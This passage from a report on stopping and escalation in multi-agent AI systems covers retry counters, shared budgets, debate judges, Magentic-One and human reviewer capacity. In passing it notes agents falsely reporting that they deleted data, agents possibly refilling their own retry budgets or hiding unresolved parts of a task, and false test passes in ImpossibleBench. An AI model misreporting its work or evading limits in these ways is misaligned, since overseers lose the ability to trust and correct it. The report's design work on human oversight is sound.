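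The program also has to lower the counter in every round. If it does so only after a rejection it can parse, verifier replies it can't parse will trigger retries without lowering the counter, and the loop can repeat forever.

The program also needs to lower the counter of remaining attempts and save it before testing each draft, so that a crash counts as an attempt. If the program waits until the end of the round, a draft that crashes both the test runner and the control program leaves the counter unchanged, and the same draft crashes them again after the restart.

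Without timeouts, the counter limits rounds but not time, because a call that hangs also stops the count. Shrivastava proved that his writer–critic loop halts within its maximum number of rounds for any sequence of drafts, including adversarial ones. The round number rises by exactly one each time, and no setting can turn off the final check. Like Liu's proof, Shrivastava's depends on every call returning.

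An agent may keep working after a timeout and reply late. The control program must ignore late replies, or an approval from a slow verifier could close a case that a person is already deciding.

Finally, when the counter reaches zero, the protocol must allow only escalation. If it moves to Accepted instead, rejected work gets through. If it moves to Failed, the case stays in a log and is not escalated. If it starts a new run with a full counter, the loop may never end.

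The proof also assumes that the control program keeps running. If it stops, a watchdog on a separate machine can raise an alarm for any case still open at time $D$.

None of these conditions prevents false acceptance, such as GPT-5's improper passes in *ImpossibleBench*, or determines how large $N$ should be.

### Limits inside limits

Many systems put one loop inside another. Suppose a generator has five attempts to satisfy the tests. A reviewer then judges the result and can send it back, for up to four outer rounds. If those fail too, a planner can start over with a new plan, up to three plans in all. Each limit looks modest, but together they allow

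$$3 \times 4 \times 5 = 60$$

attempts. At $2 each, those attempts would cost $120, and at ten minutes each, they would take ten hours. In the earlier example with rounds at that price, the case should have gone to a person after seven rejections.

The total doubles from 60 to 120 attempts if all three settings count only retries after a first try, because they then allow six attempts, five outer rounds and four plans.

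The inner counter goes back up whenever an outer round begins, so it doesn't always fall. Floyd solved this problem by comparing ordered lists of numbers from left to right, so that the first difference decides which list is lower.

| Event | Plans, outer rounds and attempts left |
|---|---|
| The case arrives | (3, 4, 5) |
| Five attempts have failed | (3, 4, 0) |
| The second outer round begins | (3, 3, 5) |
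| All four outer rounds have failed | (3, 1, 0) |
| The second plan begins | (2, 4, 5) |
| All three plans have failed | (1, 1, 0) |

The current plan and outer round each count as remaining until the next one begins. Groups are compared from left to right, so (3, 3, 5) is lower than (3, 4, 0) because its second number is smaller. Every step lowers the group, and a group of non-negative whole numbers can't keep falling forever in this order, so the loop ends. To guarantee escalation, the last row must lead to a person.

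Without a limit on outer rounds, no value to the left of the inner counter decreases, so the attempts can continue forever in batches of five. The scanner in *When Agents Do Not Stop* looks for this gap in bound coverage.

Floyd's order guarantees that the loop ends, but it doesn't set a deadline. The inner counter can reset to any number, as long as a counter to its left has decreased. If an agent could choose how many attempts each outer round gets, it might choose a million, so nobody could calculate $D$ in advance.

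A single limit on total attempts for the whole case avoids these problems. The developer might allow 20 attempts and keep the nested limits only to decide when the agents should change their approach. The control program then escalates after the twentieth attempt, whatever plan or round the agents have reached.

### One budget for a team

Delegation creates the same problem, because each new task can have its own limit. A limit of ten attempts per task would have allowed 8,260 attempts across the 826 child tasks of the July Codex run.

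Sub-agents must therefore draw on the budget of the case they serve. Suppose an agent may make $b$ more model calls. It can give shares $b_1, \dots, b_k$ to sub-agents and keep $b_0$ for itself, provided that

$$b_0 + b_1 + \dots + b_k \leq b.$$

For example, an orchestrator with a budget of 60 calls uses one to make a plan, gives 20 each to two sub-agents and keeps 19. Splitting the budget never raises the total, and every call lowers it by one. A case that starts with $B$ calls can therefore use at most $B$, however many agents or levels of delegation it involves. Deciding to create another agent also takes a call, so delegation uses up the budget even if the new agents do nothing useful.

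Agents can return unused calls to the pool, because this doesn't raise the total, but they must not be able to add new ones. If an orchestrator can grant itself 20 more calls whenever it expects the next attempt to work, there is no limit on the number of calls.

An agent might refill its retry budget in ways that may not be obvious, such as closing a case and opening a new one for the same work, or putting a revised draft back into a queue as a new message. The budget should therefore be tied to the original request, and only a person should be able to increase it.

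A team of agents can also fail to escalate an unresolved problem by leaving it out of the final answer. Suppose an orchestrator divides a job into four parts, and the third uses up its share of the budget without passing its check. The orchestrator could write an answer that looks complete from the other three, and the verifier might accept it. To prevent this, the control program should keep a list of the parts and refuse to accept the job while any part remains open. The job then goes to a person when the shared budget runs out.

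### Why escalation should not need agreement

When the counter forces escalation without asking the agents, every stuck case reaches a person. A developer might instead want the agents to agree before the system interrupts anyone, but then fewer stuck cases get escalated. Suppose each of three agents would support escalation in 80% of stuck cases, independently of the others. If all three have to agree, only $0.8^3$, or 51%, of stuck cases reach a person. If one agent is enough, 99% do, though the share might be closer to 80% for three copies of the same model, since their decisions are less likely to be independent.

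A theorem about computer networks shows how hard it can be to guarantee agreement. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, considered a group of processes that must all decide on the same value, 0 or 1. They made these assumptions:

- Each process follows a fixed rule, with no randomness.
- Every message arrives correctly and exactly once, but can take any length of time.
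- The processes have no synchronized clocks, so they can't use timeouts.
- One process may stop, and the others can't tell whether it has stopped or is only slow.

Under these assumptions, every protocol that can reach either decision, and never reaches both, has a possible run in which nobody ever decides.

The proof follows open situations, in which both decisions are still possible. Suppose no starting situation were open. Changing the starting values one process at a time would then lead from a start that always ends in 0 to one that always ends in 1. At some step, two starts that differ only in one process's value would lead to different decisions. But if that process stopped immediately, the others couldn't distinguish the two starts and would have to make the same decision in both. So at least one starting situation is open.

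Fischer and colleagues then proved that any waiting message can arrive, perhaps after some others, in a way that keeps the outcome open. Repeating this forever produces what this report calls a livelock, a run in which every message arrives and no process stops, but the processes never reach a decision. A protocol therefore can't guarantee a decision if even one process might have stopped.

The theorem applies to AI agents only by analogy. It assumes deterministic processes without clocks, but language models usually choose their words at random, and control programs have clocks. Agents in a debate generally fail to agree because they judge the question differently, which the theorem doesn't cover. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result doesn't make agreement impossible in practice. They called for more realistic assumptions about timing or weaker requirements, such as reaching a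 decision with probability 1.

Still, the processes in the theorem are honest, make no errors and are designed to agree, yet they can't guarantee a decision without an addition such as a clock. In a generator–verifier system, the control program already has a clock and a counter. It can use them to escalate on its own, so the developer has no reason to make escalation depend on a vote.

### Loops and handovers

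"Retry until approved" has no retry counter. It ends only if the verifier approves the work, and it has no step for escalating to a person.

A cap on retries stops the loop from running forever, but many capped loops then return their last draft, which makes an unresolved case look finished. Shrivastava's program returns the reason for stopping along with the draft, so the receiving software can distinguish a draft the verifier approved from one returned because the loop reached its cap.

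The last draft may not be the best, either. Choosing the highest-scoring round for each of Shrivastava's test questions would have raised average quality by 0.115 above the six-round baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is probably too high, because the same noisy scores were used to choose the best rounds and to measure the improvement. It still suggests that a person should receive the earlier drafts too.

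The protocol proved above is a capped loop that hands unresolved cases to a person. Of Macedo's terminal states, "success" and "no-op" can close a case, while "blocked", "stalled" and "exhausted" must send it to a person.

Routing between specialists needs a limit on handovers instead of rejections, as the case of the missing password showed.

If each specialist gets only one turn, a team of five can pass a case around for at most five turns before it goes to a person. The password case would reach a person after two. But this rule also blocks useful returns, such as when the operations agent supplies the password and the coding agent has to finish the repair. A limit of perhaps ten handovers would allow such returns and still guarantee that the process ends, if each turn has a time limit.

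### An orchestrator that counts stalls

Magentic-One (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) is a team of agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code under the direction of an orchestrator. The system has two nested loops.

In the outer loop, the orchestrator writes down known facts, guesses and a plan. In each round of the inner loop, it answers five questions: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether the team is making progress, which agent should act next and what that agent should do. If the team is looping or making no progress, a stall counter goes up by one.

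In Fourney and colleagues' experiments, the inner loop continued until the stall counter exceeded two. The orchestrator then returned to the outer loop to work out what had gone wrong and revise the plan, after which the other agents cleared their histories and started again.

The stall counter can prevent a lot of wasted work, but it doesn't bound the whole loop. It rises only if the orchestrator recognises a stall, so it has the weaknesses of any detector that relies on a model's judgment. Reaching the threshold also triggers a new plan, so a team that stalled three times under every plan could replan forever.

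The system stops when it reaches a separate limit on attempts or time, which the developer sets. Microsoft's source code for the AutoGen version requires a stall limit but allows the turn limit to be empty.

Microsoft's newer framework includes a workflow based on the same design. A July example sets limits of ten rounds, three stalls and two resets (Microsoft, 2026). The team stops after ten rounds if the round count continues through resets, but its three plans could take 30 rounds in total if each reset restarted the count, so a developer should check which rule applies.

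Magentic-One doesn't escalate, even with a firm limit. When the loops end, the orchestrator gives a final answer or its "best educated guess". Fourney and colleagues wanted agents to have such guesses ready when they ran out of time on a benchmark, where a wrong answer typically scores no worse than a missing one. In ordinary use, a wrong guess that someone relies on can do much more harm than a missing answer.

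*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a variant in which the user has to approve a new plan before work continues, whenever the orchestrator decides that it needs one. A stall therefore reaches a person only if the orchestrator recognises it and someone is at the screen. Even then, the user is only approving a plan, and may approve one reasonable-looking plan after another without ever finding out that the requirements conflict.

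Microsoft's documentation for the newer framework shows a similar setting for plan approval, but the example turns it off.

### Debates with and without a judge

A debate that continues until the agents agree has the same flaw as "retry until approved". Both end only if the agents agree, and some pairs never do. Counting rounds doesn't help unless reaching the limit triggers an action.

A debate with fixed rounds and a judge always ends if every call has a timeout. But the judge normally picks a winner, so the case counts as decided even if neither agent changed its answer. This may be acceptable when the question has a correct answer and the judge is reliable, but the judge has no authority to make choices that belong to the company, such as which rounding rule to use.

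The developer could let the judge answer "undecided" and send those cases to a person, but escalation would then depend on whether the judge model reports its uncertainty. The developer could avoid this dependence by escalating every debate in which the agents still disagree after the last round. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiment, this rule would have sent 174 of the 1,000 disputes between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to a person, while a judge would have sent none. The rule would not catch debates in which the agents agree on a wrong answer.

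### Five passes or ten failures

Some loops require several approvals in a row. Huang and Yang (2025) used such a loop to solve five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (*Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*).

The model writes a solution and tries to improve it. A verifier, which is the same model with different instructions, lists errors and gaps in the reasoning. An optional step reviews this list and removes false complaints. The model then revises its solution, and the verifier checks it again. The program accepts a solution only if it passes five checks.

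The optional review guards against endless objections like those in the outage notice example. Huang and Yang observed that their verifier sometimes objected to steps that mathematicians would consider obvious.

Their paper states only that the program declines a solution if serious problems persist. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports the exact numbers from running their published code. A failed check resets the count of passes to zero, so the five passes must be consecutive. Ten consecutive failures end the run without a solution, and no run lasts longer than 30 iterations. The researchers started up to 100 runs per problem, which allows up to 3,000 iterations per problem. On two problems from the harder part of their test set, no run produced a solution.

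Stopping only after five passes or ten failures in a row doesn't guarantee that a run ends, because neither count ever gets past one when checks alternately pass and fail. If each iteration contains one check and a borderline solution has a 50% chance of passing each check, the 30-iteration cap would end about 62% of runs.

Requiring five passes greatly reduces false acceptance in a single run. If a wrong proof passes each check with probability 20%, independently, it passes five particular checks in a row with probability $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. A whole run gives it several chances to do this, which raises the probability to about 0.6%. Across 100 such runs, the chance of accepting at least one wrong proof is 43%. The extra checks don't help if the verifier can't recognise a particular error at all.

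When no run succeeds, *IMO 2025 Problem Solver* (Yang and Huang, 2025) reports the failure to whoever started it and doesn't present a rejected proof as the answer, but nothing assigns the problem to a person. Its instructions also give "no timeout" as the default for each agent, so a user who wants a guaranteed end has to set a timeout.

### The structures compared

| Structure | Does it always stop? | Does it always escalate what is unresolved? | Assumptions |
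|---|---|---|---|
| Retry until approved | No | No | It stops only if the verifier eventually approves |
| Capped loop that returns the last draft | Yes | No | The cap covers the whole loop, and every call has a timeout |
| Capped loop that hands over | Yes | Yes | As above, and agents can't change the counter, zero leads only to a person, and the control program keeps running |
| Routing between specialists | Only with a limit on handovers | Only if that limit leads to a person | Every handover counts, and every turn has a timeout |
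| Magentic-One | Only with a limit on rounds or time | No, it may return a guess | The developer sets the limit, and calls return |
| *Magentic-UI* | Not from plan approval alone | Only stalls that the orchestrator recognises | A user is present |
| Debate until consensus | No | No | It stops only if the agents eventually agree |
| Debate with fixed rounds and a judge | Yes | No, the judge decides | Every call has a timeout |
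| Huang and Yang's pipeline | Yes, because of the cap of 30 | No, it reports that it found no solution | The user sets a timeout, or every call returns |

Suppose a billing agent works honestly and has ten attempts to pass two tests that require opposite rounding rules. It can't pass both, so the outcome depends on what the protocol does after the tenth attempt.

A loop that stops after ten attempts and returns the last draft would return the version that rounds half-cents down. With a limit of nine, it would return the version that rounds them up. A customer would pay 12 or 13 cents for a 12.5-cent charge depending on whether a developer had chosen an even or an odd limit.

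In Magentic-One, the orchestrator might recognise the alternation and count three stalls. It would then make a new plan, but no plan can change the tests, so the team would stall again. When the run reached the developer's limit, the orchestrator would report its best guess about the repair. It might mention the contradiction there, but the design doesn't require it to.

In a capped loop that hands over, the control program gives the case to a person after the tenth rejection. A watchdog that checks for progress would trigger the handover after round 4, and a generator that detected the contradiction could request it after round 2. Developers can add any number of these early handovers without weakening the proof, because each one can only end the loop sooner. If the watchdog misses the problem and the generator never requests help, the counter still reaches zero and the control program hands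 over the case.

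## Does an escalated case reach a person who can act?

The proof for the capped loop covers only what happens up to the point where the control program hands the case over, because the developer doesn't control the mail server or the recipient's calendar. The billing case might go to an engineer who is on holiday, or to a shared inbox that everyone assumes someone else reads. It might also go to someone who can edit the tests but has no say over the company's rounding rule. In each of these cases, the log would show an escalation even though nobody had made a decision.

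### Sending and receiving

The two generals problem, a thought experiment from the 1970s, shows why no protocol can guarantee that both sides know a message arrived. Two generals camp on opposite sides of a city. They win if they attack together and lose if one attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes nine o'clock but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The other sends a confirmation but can't be sure that it arrived.

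More confirmations can't guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan did guarantee one, using as few messages as possible. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost, or the sender would attack alone. But then the generals could leave out the last message, so the plan didn't use as few as possible.

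Escalation is easier because the two sides don't have to act at the same moment. The control program needs only one acknowledgement that a person has the case. If none arrives, the program can't determine whether the notice or the reply went missing, but it can resend the notice. A duplicate does no harm if both copies carry the same case number.

Sending a notice several times makes it unlikely that every copy is lost. If a channel loses 5% of notices, independently of one another, it loses three in a row once in 8,000 times. But if the address is wrong, all three are lost. A second contact on a different channel provides a backup in that case, and also when the first person receives the notice but is asleep. If each contact fails to respond within half an hour 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail 4% of the time. The rate is higher if something such as a public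 holiday tends to keep both away at once.

The program also has to distinguish automatic replies from a person accepting the case. A mail server's receipt shows only that a message reached an inbox, and an automatic holiday reply suggests that nobody is reading it. The program should keep looking for a person until someone accepts the case under their own name. It should then keep the case open until that person records a decision, because people can accept a case and forget it.

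*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends linking every agent to a named, accountable owner. It also recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back actions. In the billing case, the owner must also be able to choose the rounding rule or get an answer from someone who can.

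### What the system does while it waits

In most cases the system should hold the work. The control program saves the drafts, starts no more rounds and releases nothing. The billing program in use stays as it was, so a day's wait does little harm. If other people have changed the code in the meantime, the verifier has to run its tests again before the work continues.

If the agent has already changed something outside the loop, the program should undo the change as well as hold the case. For example, an agent that stops after moving half of a company's customer records into a new format leaves the database unusable until someone finishes or reverses the job. The program can undo a change only if the developer planned for it and the step is reversible, so it can't take back an email to a customer.

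Sometimes waiting itself does harm. If the billing program has to send invoices tonight, the system needs a safe state, one it can stay in without making matters worse. It might send the invoices that contain no half-cents and hold the rest. The developer has to choose this fallback in advance because nobody may be available when the case arises.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a rule that the big agent platforms have converged on. An agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person and resumes "only on the basis of an explicit, recorded decision". If nobody responds, the agent stays paused. Developers may want to add a timeout so that an unanswered case doesn't block everything else, but the original fault can then return, depending on what the agent does when the timeout expires.

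| If nobody answers in time | What happens to the billing case |
|---|---|
| The program resumes retrying | The loop starts again with a full counter |
| The program approves by default | A draft that failed a test goes into use |
| The program closes the case | The contradiction stays in a log |
| The program asks the next contact and keeps holding | The case stays open and nothing goes into use |

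Suppose the program makes twelve attempts in two hours, sends a notice, waits four hours for an answer and then resumes. It makes 48 attempts a day, which cost $96 if each costs $2. Over a ten-day office closure, that comes to 480 attempts and 40 unanswered notices. Each batch of attempts has a limit, but there is no limit on how many times the program can repeat the whole cycle of attempts, notice and wait.

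Approving work by default when nobody responds is worse, because any unanswered case could become a false acceptance. After twelve attempts, the last draft rounds half-cents down, and customers would be charged by that rule because a manager was away. A timeout can safely change who receives the notice or move the system into its safe state, but it should never accept the work or restart the attempts.

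### How many cases people can handle

A company that runs 2,000 tasks a day and escalates 5% of them has 100 cases to review each day. At 15 minutes each, they take 25 hours of human work. If a reviewer can spend six hours a day on cases, the company needs five reviewers.

With only three reviewers, the team can decide 72 cases a day, and the backlog grows by 28 a day. After ten working days, 280 cases are waiting, so a new case waits nearly four working days for a decision. The control program still sends every notice on time, and someone may acknowledge each one, but the wait keeps growing as long as the load stays the same.

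Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking metrics such as queue age and time per approval. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. With three reviewers and the same escalation rate, the company could run 1,440 tasks a day without building a backlog.

Combining cases with the same cause can save more time. The contradictory rounding tests might stop a dozen runs in one day, and one decision would settle them all. If 40 of the 100 cases came from five such causes, reviewers would face 65 decisions, or a little over 16 hours of work, which three people could manage. Detectors add to the reviewers' work, since most of their alarms are false when stuck runs are rare.

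### Reviewers who stop reading

People who receive many alerts tend to pay less attention to each one, which researchers call alarm fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Recent evidence on AI agents mostly concerns permission requests, where a person must approve or deny an action before the agent takes it. Permission requests differ from stuck cases, but the same people may have to answer both.

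*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about agents' requests for approval. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may well understate such habits. The paper also cites a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

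*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to measuring mistakes. In its experiment, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action individually. Another first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

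In the group with standing rules, 148 of 245 unrequested actions (60%) went ahead, 133 of them with a participant's personal approval. In the group that judged every action, about 40% went ahead. Fatigue probably isn't the main explanation, because judging 18 actions is unlikely to exhaust anyone, and the group with standing rules let more through despite seeing only 10.9 prompts on average. Reducing the number of prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that people judge the remaining ones better.

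Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled the effect of load. His simulated reviewer is fully reliable for the first $C$ reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%:

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far. With $C = 25$, a system that sent every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while one that sent only 64% of actions let 42% through. The flood of harmless requests had used up the attention that the dangerous ones needed.

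In this model, one person judging all 100 of the company's daily cases would handle about 56 of them reliably, while four people with 25 cases each would handle all of them reliably. Turan assumed the shape of the curve and didn't measure it on people, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. His remedy of escalating less doesn't apply directly to stuck cases, because a program can't safely settle them by itself. But routine permission requests still shouldn't go to the people who have to resolve stuck cases.

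A tired reviewer may be tempted to accept the latest draft of a stuck case, which puts rejected work into use, or to allow another ten attempts. Allowing more attempts looks more cautious, but if nothing else changes, the billing case comes back two hours later and the reviewer can click the same button again, so the loop continues without anyone making a decision. The form could prevent some of this by making the reviewer state what has changed, such as a requirement or a test, before it grants more attempts.

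*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also lists measures such as rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers with the expertise to judge the work. It advises against using reviewers who benefit from the output they approve. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. That would give a company the error rate of its own reviewers, which it can't get from published studies of other people doing other tasks.

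### What the hand-over contains

Fifteen minutes per case is realistic only if the person doesn't have to reconstruct what happened. According to tianpan.co's *The Self-Correction Loop That Shared Its Verifier's Blind Spot*, a hand-over should contain the original task, every attempted output with its score, the verifier's objection and the agent's own account of why it couldn't finish. For stuck cases, it would also help to include what changed between rounds and the exact decision the person has to make. For the billing agent, the first page could look like this.

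| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Repair the rounding of charges to whole cents without editing the tests |
| Attempts | Four, each passing 39 of 40 tests, with links to the drafts |
| Objections | For 12.5 cents, one test expects 13 and another expects 12 |
| What changed between rounds | Drafts 1 and 3 are identical, and so are drafts 2 and 4 |
| Current state | The old version is still in use, and the agents have stopped |
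| Decision needed | Which rounding rule does the company want, and who will correct the other test? |

The control program should fill in every row except the last from its own records. Shapira and colleagues found agents that reported deleting confidential information while the data was still accessible, so an agent's summary can't replace the record. The Singapore document also mentions research anticipating attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit automation bias. A model can draft the question in the last row, as long as the person can check it against the rows above.

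A question such as "May the agent continue?" encourages the person to say yes without resolving the contradiction. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one of the platforms in the Singapore document, offers two ways to involve a person. One asks the user to confirm a proposed action, and the other returns control so the person can change parameters or add information. Stuck cases usually need the second, because answering yes or no doesn't specify which rounding rule the agents should follow.

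To test whether hand-overs work, Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers completed workflows and asking them to work out what happened and where someone could have intervened. If this regularly takes forty minutes, the company needs better hand-overs or more than twice as many reviewers.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so the requirement usually wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar control. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on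 it.

These duties don't apply yet. Under an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

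Article 14 sets no deadline for a case to reach a person. It gives people the means to intervene but doesn't require the system to notify them. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closer by describing built-in constraints that the system can't override and mechanisms that inform the overseer "if, when and how to intervene". A retry counter outside the agents fits the first description and an escalation notice fits the second, but a recital creates no duty of its own, and this one sets no deadline either.

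According to VDE, a German engineering association, Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend its use if risks or malfunctions arise, and to appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. The rule on authority would exclude a reviewer who can see the billing contradiction but can't get it resolved. It doesn't specify how quickly the appointed person must respond to a case.

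The Act also asks providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it gives providers and deployers unequal responsibility for reducing the bias. Awareness is a modest aim, because a reviewer with a hundred cases to clear may know about the bias and still approve cases without checking them.

A technical standard could eventually set a time limit. The draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses titled "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Safe state transition". It is unclear from the titles whether the draft sets a limit in minutes or leaves providers to derive one from the risk. DIN, the German standards body, held a public enquiry on the draft until 7 October 2026, so the text may still change. There is also an international draft, *Guidance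 for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

For now, a company that wants a deadline has to set one itself. If the loop can run for up to two hours and the program then tries two contacts for half an hour each, the company can promise that after three hours either someone has taken the case or neither contact has responded. If neither responds, the work stays on hold, and the case belongs at the top of a list that someone reads every morning.
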